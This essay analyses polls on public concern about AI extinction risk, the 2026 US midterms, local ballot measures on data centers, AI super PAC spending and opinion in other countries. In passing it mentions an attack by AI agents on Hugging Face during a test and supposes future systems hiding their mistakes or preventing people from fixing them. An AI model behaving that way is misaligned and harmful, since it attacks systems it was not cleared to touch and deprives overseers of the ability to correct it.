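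Another survey suggests that many people expect future AI to be much like today's. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), the spring survey in which 45% were concerned about AI ending the human race, respondents compared AI with professionals at various tasks, both today and a decade from now.

| Task | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
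| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

Apart from medicine and driving, the changes are small enough to be due to chance. Yet 54% of the same sample thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so eventually. Some of them presumably expect this to take much longer than ten years. Others may have repeated their first set of answers because the two long grids looked alike.

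Some people who fear AI don't expect superintelligence. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% said AI will destroy humanity someday, and 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central (2025). The two figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents must have agreed with both claims. These people could be thinking of misuse, since a terrorist wouldn't need an AI smarter than humans.

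Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025. Respondents expected superhuman AI to take much longer than AI at the level of human experts, though very few thought superhuman AI would never be developed. Few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, even though they had just been told in the survey that, according to many AI researchers, the step might take only months or even weeks.

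The argument that AI improves slowly has weakened more in 2026 than the other reasons for thinking the risk is distant, but fast progress on software tasks doesn't prove that superintelligence is close. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as an affordable system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% overall chance by 2039. Most experts therefore still agree with people who think the most dangerous systems are more than a decade away, although experts have underestimated AI progress before.

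The public's expectations of AI don't seem to be changing much. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked the public and superforecasters how important AI would be in 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

### AI as a normal technology

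Even if AI improves quickly, there may be time to deal with its dangers because people adopt new technology slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of his work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes between invention, innovation and diffusion. A large language model is an invention, and a product that uses it, such as a code editor, is an innovation. Diffusion takes further time because people have to start using the product and change how they work. He stresses that a model's good score doesn't show that any product built on it is useful.

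The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by forecasters who expect rapid progress, quotes much of the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that it responds to. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are hard to check. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of testing had to be safe before the next could be larger. Although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

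Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They think its risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it, so they mean their argument to hold even if AI research speeds up enormously. A hospital or bank that introduces a system gradually can notice its faults while they are still small. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't count against laws on existing harms such as deepfakes.

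The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. In one study, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without a formal decision by their hospitals. The group also argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a future AI that learns as efficiently wouldn't need two decades. Most importantly, its scenario depends on only a few adopters: the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies can use their own models for research without anyone's permission, and the group expects this to start a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years.

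The figures on doctors are less impressive than they look, because asking a chatbot for a second opinion is very different from letting it run a ward. The point about AI companies is much stronger, because if a dangerous system can do damage from inside the company that built it, it doesn't matter that hospitals are slow to buy it.

The attack on Hugging Face counts against the claim that the risks come mainly from deployment, because it happened during a test, not while the agents were working for a customer. But people noticed and studied the attack, and within three months the leading companies had promised new checks on their models. People normally correct errors this way, and it may keep working as long as the systems are too weak to hide their mistakes or prevent people from fixing them.

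Many forecasters expect smaller accidents first. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters think that if AI causes an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. Some expect such events to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules before anything kills a tenth of humanity.

It is doubtful, though, that much of the public feels safe because it trusts society to adopt AI carefully. In the Bryson Gillette survey, half of Americans expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, and they presumably lack that trust.

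### Present harms and distant ones

A simpler explanation is that people worry about things they can picture, so someone who believes extinction is possible can still worry more about a fake video of their daughter. In the spring 2026 survey, 63% of respondents were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 54% about the erosion of privacy, and 18% about the end of the human race.

In a 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities tried to measure everyday worry about AI instead of the concern people report when a pollster brings it up. It asked how much people worried, day to day, about AI's negative effects on their own lives and on society. Most people (72%) worried only a little or not at all, though daily worry may have risen since. Worry was more closely linked to expecting AI to do more harm than good overall than to expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that losing a job is easier to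 imagine than extinction, and that people brood more about problems they can do something about. It also suggests that a question about overall harm would naturally predict worry better because it covers everything people dislike about AI.

Psychologists call how distant an event feels its psychological distance. In Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's theory, an event can feel distant because it is far off in time or space, because it happens to other people, or because it may not happen. The more distant it feels, the more abstractly people think about it. Extinction from AI would happen to everyone, but it is uncertain, and most people think of it as far in the future.

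In YouGov's survey, 61% of respondents thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. This is consistent with people expecting AI's important effects to happen elsewhere, though a retired person might instead expect to die before those effects occur. It is also unclear whether making a threat feel closer would change much. Researchers have tried this with climate change for years, with mixed results.

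### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics such as Timnit Gebru fear that stories about extinction distract people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then asked how worried the participants were about different dangers.

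Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. Reading headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence that one kind of worry doesn't simply replace the other. The critics could still be right about legislators' time, which is limited. Reading a few headlines also influences people much less than months of news coverage does.

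People can worry about extinction without making it their top priority. Matthew Coleman, Lucius Caviola and colleagues studied 2,541 people in the United States and China in 2023. Participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing human extinction, but saw it as one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%, and thought it would have to be about 30% before preventing it should be the very highest priority.

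A 30% risk over the rest of the century comes to less than 5% over the next ten years if the yearly rate is constant. Someone who puts the chance that AI ends humanity at 5% could favour a large safety budget and still think that hospitals should come first. Many people would agree, though a longtermist would strongly object.

One reason for the disagreement is that most people give little weight to future generations unless reminded of them. In a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert, Caviola and Nadira Faber, participants compared a world without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the step from 80% to everyone was worse than the step from nobody to 80%. When the researchers told participants that humanity would otherwise have a wonderful future, about three quarters thought so.

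None of this depends on how fast AI improves. A new model can lead people to expect the risk sooner, but it doesn't determine how much they care about people who haven't been born, or make extinction any easier to imagine. Pollsters could find out which reason matters more by showing half of a sample how much faster recent AI had advanced than the public predicted, then asking everyone to estimate the risk over the next 10 and 50 years and say how much they worry about it. If the informed group gave higher estimates for the next 10 years but worried no more than the others, faster AI progress alone would be unlikely to make people treat the risk as urgent.

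## Does the concern affect votes and policy preferences?

Fear of extinction from AI probably decided very few votes in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. AI data centers mattered in some races, but mainly because of electricity bills, water and distrust of big technology companies. Many more people, including most Republicans, support slower and more regulated AI development, though polls rarely show how much of this support comes from fear of extinction.

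### Why do so few voters rank AI as a top issue?

In The Argument's poll of early June 2026, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain and his colleagues found that 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI as important.

That leaves 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and ranked AI as a top issue, or about 7% of those who thought it likely. Another 4% of voters ranked AI but didn't think extinction likely, which is about 5% of the remaining 73%. So voters who thought extinction likely were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a top issue. Rounding could move the 7% by several points, but even at 11%, nearly nine in ten of these voters considered two other issues more pressing. About two thirds of the voters who ranked AI didn't think extinction likely, so they presumably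 had jobs or something else in mind.

The Argument's headline claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Denise, the invented school secretary, might pick grocery prices and health care and still care a good deal about AI. She might also expect the danger to come long after the next election, or think that her vote can't affect it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, mentioned killer robots to a reporter but told the Los Angeles Times that his main worry was losing his job. He said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Voters also can't use an issue to choose between candidates who say the same thing about it, or nothing.

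Jain thinks the danger will remain theoretical until voters see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022. His poll offers some support for this, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are the most exposed to AI.

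The comparison with abortion is limited because people couldn't vote in response to an extinction, so a smaller disaster would have to change their minds first. The Argument's poll was taken before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the break-in was in the news for months before the midterms.

### What drove votes in November 2026?

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms, and voter surveys gave very different impressions of how much AI influenced the result.

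| Survey | What voters had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | Rate how much each of five issues mattered to their House vote | 23% "crucial", another 33% "major" |
| NBC News exit poll | Choose the country's most important problem from six options | Not an option |
| Cygnal | Say what drove their vote | 1% |

The first result comes from Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). CNN reported the same 23%, but probably not independently, because NBC ran its exit poll with other news organisations, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026). The 1% comes from Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes him calling AI "literally the bottom option".

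Most of the difference comes from whether issues had to compete. In the NBC poll, a voter could call every issue crucial, and many came close. 90% said government corruption was a crucial or major factor, and 89% said so of the cost of living. AI and data centers came last of the five at 56%, so the other two issues must have scored at least that much. The average number of issues that a voter called crucial or major was therefore at least

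$$0.90 + 0.89 + 0.56 + 0.56 + 0.56 = 3.47$$

out of five. Someone who rates three or four issues this highly can still name only one as the main reason for their vote. Denise could call the cost of living crucial and AI a major factor, and Cygnal would count her only under the cost of living.

NBC also combined AI with data centers, while Buchanan spoke only of AI. A voter who blamed a data center for a high electricity bill could have counted toward NBC's 56% and still have told Cygnal that prices drove their vote. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin quote Lori Lodes, who runs the advocacy group Climate Power, describing data centers as an issue that "really defined affordability".

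The 1% is the better guide to salience, since the 56% shows only that many people were thinking about AI. Neither figure shows how many people voted differently because of it. Someone who called AI crucial may have been a loyal Democrat who would have voted the same way anyway, while a candidate's attacks on technology billionaires may have swayed a voter who didn't call it crucial. Even 1% of voters could decide a very close race, because the margin changes by two points if they switch from one candidate to the other.

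Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centers helped Democrats. In a survey of 1,000 adults in August, 48% of those who opposed a data center in their community planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The researchers who ran the survey report in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) that the link remained after they accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have then adopted their candidates' position on data centers, and a single survey can't rule this out.

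CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the effect was large. Most Republicans in its exit poll opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

### Did voters reject data centers because they feared AI?

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and opponents of development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers, according to Mills. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

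Some reports exaggerated this. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) said all ten states "voted to ban them", but the votes were held by towns and counties, and the article counted at least six that voted for outright bans. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that many measures applied only to projects above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days.

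The places that voted also weren't typical. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and measures tend to reach the ballot where residents are already angry. In Trenton, Ohio, neighbours gathered signatures after they learned of plans for a data center, and 80% of voters then approved a ban on large ones. Still, the results fit the national polls. In the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

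People mostly give local reasons for this opposition. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that when Quinnipiac asked in March, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use. When respondents to the August survey explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Fear of extinction could only be part of that 13%. The one example the researchers quote is from someone who wants AI better regulated and "proven safe" before any massive deployment, which could reflect almost any fear about AI.

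Concern about extinction may have influenced votes indirectly. Two thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI will do society more harm than good, and CBS found that these voters were the ones who opposed data centers. People who dislike AI for several reasons, including the risk of extinction, may be more willing to believe the worst about a nearby data center. But Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. Alex Roark, a former federal communications official, thought the votes were about a few people having too much power.

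Stuart Adams's defeat shows how strongly a local grievance can influence voters. Adams, the longest-serving president of Utah's state senate, had championed an AI campus north of the Great Salt Lake that could use up to 9 gigawatts. Residents feared for their water and the electricity grid, and in June he lost the Republican primary by 43% to 34%. Nobody has claimed that concern about superintelligence contributed to his defeat.

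Blocking a data center is also a poor way to prevent extinction, since the company can build it elsewhere. If enough places blocked data centers, they could slow AI by making computing power scarcer. But as National Law Review points out, this would also make existing data centers more valuable, which would benefit the companies that built them.

Some winning candidates did mention extinction. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their AI risks human extinction. This line is at least as much about tech billionaires as about the risk.

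### Did the AI money matter?

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on the midterms, mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First (not the London polling company) wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

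| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races not yet called |

These figures come from NDTV Profit (2026), which took Public First's total from the group itself. An independent tracker counted a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, but it covered only House and Senate races (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

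Leading the Future's success rate is weak evidence about voters, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without it. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, which is unsurprising in a year when Democrats did well. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a heavily Republican state.

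The most direct contest was the June primary for a Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that Democrats in Manhattan rejected AI regulation.

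The positions candidates took after receiving the money are better evidence of voters' views than the donations, which mostly measure how much a few rich people care. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported the kind of state AI rules its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Both men seem to have judged that voters would rather hear this than the donors' position.

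### How many people want to slow or stop AI?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, and a substantial minority want it to stop, at least for a while. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll gave adults four options for what AI companies should do. 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. A CBS News and YouGov poll that month also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and that their views didn't closely follow party lines.

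Most voters already wanted to slow AI down before the events of summer 2026. In a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll reported by Vox, 72% of voters wanted to slow it down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, more than twice the share who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll. The institute campaigns for such a pause, but the question format could explain the gap even if the survey was unbiased. People in the institute's survey could support several approaches at once, and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose one option, and most of those who wanted less speed preferred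 slowing to stopping.

Some people in the 2025 survey supported policies that contradict each other. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. Among all adults, 23% called the possible extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few may have meant it, but others probably misread the scale because "a bad reason not to" is a confusing phrase.

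The same survey is the best indication of how much the risk of extinction affects these preferences. In it, 66% of adults called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 65% said the same about concentration of power and about AI replacing human decisions. Most of these people would therefore still have a reason to want AI developed slowly if they thought extinction was impossible.

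People also disagree widely about who should regulate AI. In Fox News' December 2025 poll, 28% of voters chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry's lead is strange, since nearly three quarters of adults told Quinnipiac the next autumn that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Polls by advocacy groups find strong support for particular laws. According to Common Dreams, more than two thirds of over 1,300 likely voters surveyed by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, agreed with the plan by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Support might be lower among people who knew that the bill's definition of superintelligence could cover existing systems. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards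 to every alternative they were offered.

In an earlier poll by the institute, support for a ban on more powerful AI depended on the alternatives offered. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that in January 2025, 48% of respondents preferred a ban to no regulation, while 18% preferred no regulation. When they could instead choose safety requirements and government approval before release, 73% favoured those. Many of the people who chose the ban probably wanted some regulation and had no milder option.

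### What if the question mentions China or a cost?

Mentioning China doesn't seem to reduce support for caution much. In the Fox poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an Associated Press and NORC poll from September 2026, in which about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. As many said the same about protecting workers, but fewer than half said it about competing with China.

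Poll wording can also make caution sound better than the alternative. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes a 2024 poll in which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. The pollster, the AI Policy Institute, described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which is hard to oppose.

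However, most Americans in the CBS poll said the United States must develop AI faster than China, even though most also wanted development to slow down. People can consistently want both if they think the American lead is large or expect China to slow down too. They may also not have noticed the conflict, because the pollsters didn't make them choose.

Quinnipiac found that 91% of adults thought it was important to have guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Support was only slightly lower when the question mentioned a slowdown, but 77% of the same sample wanted AI to slow down or stop, so most of them saw a slowdown as a benefit.

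The prospect of delayed medicine would be a much harder test of support for a pause. In the 2025 survey, 83% of adults said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while 60% said the same of competing with other countries. Opponents of a pause might therefore persuade more people with the medical argument than with the one about foreign competition. A pollster could ask half of a sample whether they support a pause and the other half whether they would support one that delayed new cancer treatments by a year.

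### Do the parties want the same policies?

Majorities of both parties support caution, but the gap between them ranges from nothing to more than 20 points.

| Survey | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Careful approach rather than being first | 75% | 75% |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | Ban rather than no regulation | 47% | 48% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Put the public interest first | 83% | 77% |
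| Fox News, May 2026 | Coordinate with other countries | About 60% | About 40% |
| Program for Public Consultation, 2026 | International treaty on large-scale AI | 82% | 78% |
| YouGov, July 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% |
| Talking Points Memo, August 2026 | Oppose a data center in their community | 76% | 52% |

The results of the two questions about other countries are the hardest to reconcile. In the Program for Public Consultation's *CG Questionnaire Iowa Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), 78% of Republicans nationally favoured working with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. But in a forced-choice question from Fox News in May, 6 in 10 Republicans preferred that the United States act independently. If both results apply to the same people, at least 38% of Republicans favour a treaty and also prefer that the United States act independently.

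This is probably because a treaty appeals to people until they are offered an alternative. A Republican who hears only "treaty" may imagine China accepting limits. On hearing "independently", the same person may remember that America would have to accept limits too. Support would probably fall once a real treaty was proposed and Donald Trump, for instance, opposed it.

The party gap on the pace of AI may have widened during the year. In July, YouGov found that Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to think AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, the AP-NORC poll found a 22-point gap on a similar question. The Democratic share was 8 points higher in the later poll, and the Republican share was 2 points lower. The two pollsters use different samples and wording, so this is only weak evidence of a change.

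Trump opposes slowing AI down, although most Republicans in both polls thought it was moving too fast. He can disagree with them without losing their support as long as they vote based on other issues. Most of them seem to, since the Republicans who opposed data centers still voted for their party.

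## How does concern compare in other countries?

People in Canada and western Europe seem about as likely as Americans to see AI as a threat to humanity's survival, and most Russians say that fears of losing control of AI are justified. Opinions on AI seem to depend less on politics in Canada and Europe than in the United States. There is little comparable evidence from poorer countries, and hardly any from China about the risk of extinction.

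| Where and when | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany, France, Spain, Canada and the United States, 13–15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 people in each | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 55–65% "almost certain", significant or moderate |
| United Kingdom, December 2025 | 1,287 adults, online | How concerned are you that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity? | 75% very or somewhat concerned |
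| Russia, 3–6 November 2026 | 1,800 adults, online | Are fears that AI's further development may escape human control justified or exaggerated? | 59% definitely or rather justified |

The questions are paraphrases, and the Russian one is a translation.

### The same questions in six countries

The six-country survey allows the fairest comparison because everyone answered the same questions over the same three days. Public First conducted it for Politico. The ranges come from a Ukrainian-language news report, Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

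The American total was 63%, lower than the 65% in at least one other country. The gap between any two countries has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the 10-point gap between the highest and lowest countries is probably real. But it is small compared with the 28-point gap between two American polls that used different wording.

Americans stand out more for how many of them are certain. Across the six countries, an average of 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with 17% in the United States. The average for the other five is therefore

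$$\frac{6 \times 12 - 17}{5} = 11\%$$

In the United States, 26% saw a moderate risk, the same as the average. It isn't clear why more Americans are certain. They may have heard more about the researchers who resigned from American AI companies in alarm, or American online panels may contain more people who choose the most extreme answer.

Between 45% and 51% of people in each country wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI, and between 31% and 40% wanted it to continue. The American figures were 48% and 31%, according to The Blaze, so Americans were among the least likely to want development to continue, even though their companies lead the industry. This is partly because 22% of Americans didn't know, compared with at most 15% of people in the country where support for continuing was highest.

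### Britain

YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned, and nine months later Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were. Both pollsters asked about something AI *could* do, and neither set a deadline. More Americans than Britons were *very* concerned (38% compared with 29%), but this may be because the attack on Hugging Face happened between the two surveys, or because the Americans were talking to an interviewer.

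Britons' fear of AI seems to have risen sharply around the time ChatGPT appeared. In 2023, YouGov found that 64% wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points in a year and 37 points since 2016. The share who saw AI as a top threat to human survival also rose 10 points.

Even after this jump, AI ranked level with meteorites (62%) as something to plan for and far behind nuclear threats (88%). Few Britons bring up extinction unprompted. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published in the week Britain hosted a 2023 summit on AI safety, reports that 18% thought first of the risk to humanity's survival when AI came up, while half thought first of everyday effects such as jobs. In another survey, researchers asked Britons to name, without a list, the three most likely causes of human extinction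 within 100 years. About 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons.

The warnings of September 2026 may have changed some people's behaviour. In an Opinium poll reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, about a third of people aged 18 to 34 said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of recent coverage, a larger share than among adults as a whole. But young people use AI more, so more of them could cut back. Self-reports are also unreliable, and usage records from the AI companies would be better evidence. In the same poll, 37% wanted to pause the most powerful AI until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18% wanted to stop it altogether.

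King Charles has spoken of AI's "existential dangers", but he was talking about its misuse in the wrong hands rather than loss of control.

### Russia

The polling firm Russian Field ran the Russian survey with the popular science magazine Naked Science. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda, 18% called fears of losing control of AI definitely justified, 41% called them rather justified, 31% called them exaggerated, and 10% found it hard to say. The newspaper gives the total for the first two groups as "more than 60%", but they add up to 59%, and rounding can't explain the difference.

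Older Russians were more likely to call the fears justified. Among people under 30, 49% did, compared with 55% of those aged 30 to 44, 62% of those aged 45 to 59, and 68% of those aged 60 and over. In the United States, YouGov found the opposite pattern in April 2023. Young adults were twice as likely as people aged 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending the human race.

The difference in wording may explain some of this reversal. YouGov asked Americans about their own worry, whereas Russian Field asked people whether a fear was reasonable. Someone can think a fear is reasonable without being very worried themselves.

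General distrust of machines doesn't seem to explain why older Russians are more worried. Naked Science's *Масштабный опрос показал, готовы ли россияне доверить свою жизнь роботу-хирургу с ИИ* reports that the survey also asked whether people would let an AI robot operate on them without a surgeon. Among people aged 60 and over, 27% would agree, compared with 29% of people under 30. Among those who called the fears of AI exaggerated, 36% would agree, compared with 27% of those who called the fears justified. So opinions about losing control of AI are only weakly related to whether people would let it operate on them.

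Far fewer Russians mention AI when a survey asks more broadly about science. In a 2025 survey that asked which scientific developments people feared, 27% gave answers about AI, up from 15% a year earlier, and 49% feared none. RB.RU's *Треть россиян боится развития ИИ, половина не боится ничего* rounds the 27% up to "a third" in its headline. The answers ranged from robots enslaving people to the loss of jobs, so the share who feared losing control of AI must have been below 27%. The news may have raised concern by November 2026, but the difference in wording probably explains much of the gap between 27% and 59%, because people who have never thought about AI escaping control can easily agree that the fear is justified.

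Gazeta.Ru's *Россияне стали меньше бояться «восстания машин»* (May 2026) claimed that Russians had become less afraid of a "machine uprising", based on a count of media coverage. According to the article, researchers at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow and the polling firm Romir found that the topic's share of publications about AI and information technology fell from about 11% in 2024 to 0.2% in 2026. The total number of these publications rose from about 500,000 to 2.5 million, but the number about an uprising still fell from roughly 55,000 to 5,000. Media coverage of a danger can fall even if public fear of it does not.

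The same researchers also surveyed 2,500 people. The share who saw AI as a "supermind" fell from 21.1% to 12.7% in two years, while 57.3% came to see it mainly as a tool. But people can see today's AI as a tool and still fear what it might become. The survey also came out before the attack on Hugging Face.

### China and Australia

Surveys of the Chinese public have mostly covered AI in general. Dreksler and colleagues conclude that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than Americans and Britons, but this is weak evidence of how much they fear extinction from it.

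Chinese officials warn about the danger from AI but also criticise others for doing so. Stanisland Magazine, which mostly covers music, reports in *AI Bill* (2026) that a foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering" in response to Dario Amodei's essay, and that President Xi Jinping said AI would "always remain under human control". The magazine presents Xi's words as a prediction, whereas Chinese officials have usually said that AI *should* stay under human control, which implies that it might not. These statements don't show what the Chinese public thinks.

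In Australia, a University of Queensland team surveyed about 1,100 people in early 2024. Respondents ranked preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes, which can fall far short of extinction, as the government's top priority on AI.

### Do left and right differ elsewhere?

Politico found that supporters of different parties in all six countries were wary of rapid AI development, but political differences were more noticeable in the United States, where 44% of Trump voters and 58% of voters on the left wanted a pause. This comparison is about the pace of AI rather than extinction, so it can't show whether liberals in other countries have become more afraid of AI ending humanity, as YouGov found American liberals have.

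If Americans take their views on AI partly from party leaders, the partisan gap should be smaller in countries where the main parties haven't taken opposing positions. The six-country survey fits this, but a smaller gap could have other causes. For example, Germans and Spaniards may have heard less about AI from politicians of any kind. The Russian results aren't broken down by party, and a breakdown wouldn't mean much in a country without real party competition.

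### The British parliamentarians' statement

In Britain, politicians from at least four parties have signed the *Campaign Statement* of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The signatories praise specialised AI but say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

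The statement is less demanding than the American *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition. Its signatories have to say only that prominent people have warned that AI will threaten extinction, not that they personally expect it to. Labour promised this kind of regulation before it won the 2024 election, so a Labour MP can sign without opposing party policy, and a Conservative can sign to embarrass the government.

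| Party | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|
| Labour | Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Anneliese Dodds |
| Conservative | Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and John Whittingdale |
| Liberal Democrat | Tim Clement-Jones |
| Plaid Cymru (Welsh nationalist) | Ben Lake |
| None | Beeban Kidron |

Browne thinks superintelligence could be "the most perilous technological development" in history, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*. He and Camrose are former ministers, which makes it easier for them to criticise official policy.

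The signatures partly reflect ControlAI's outreach. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the group began contacting parliamentarians in December 2024 and had 125 signatories by May 2026. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians, so most of those who agreed to a meeting may have signed. Emails from the public seem to have mattered much less. The essay estimates that more than 10,000 emails produced 5 to 10 signatures, or at best about one per 1,000.

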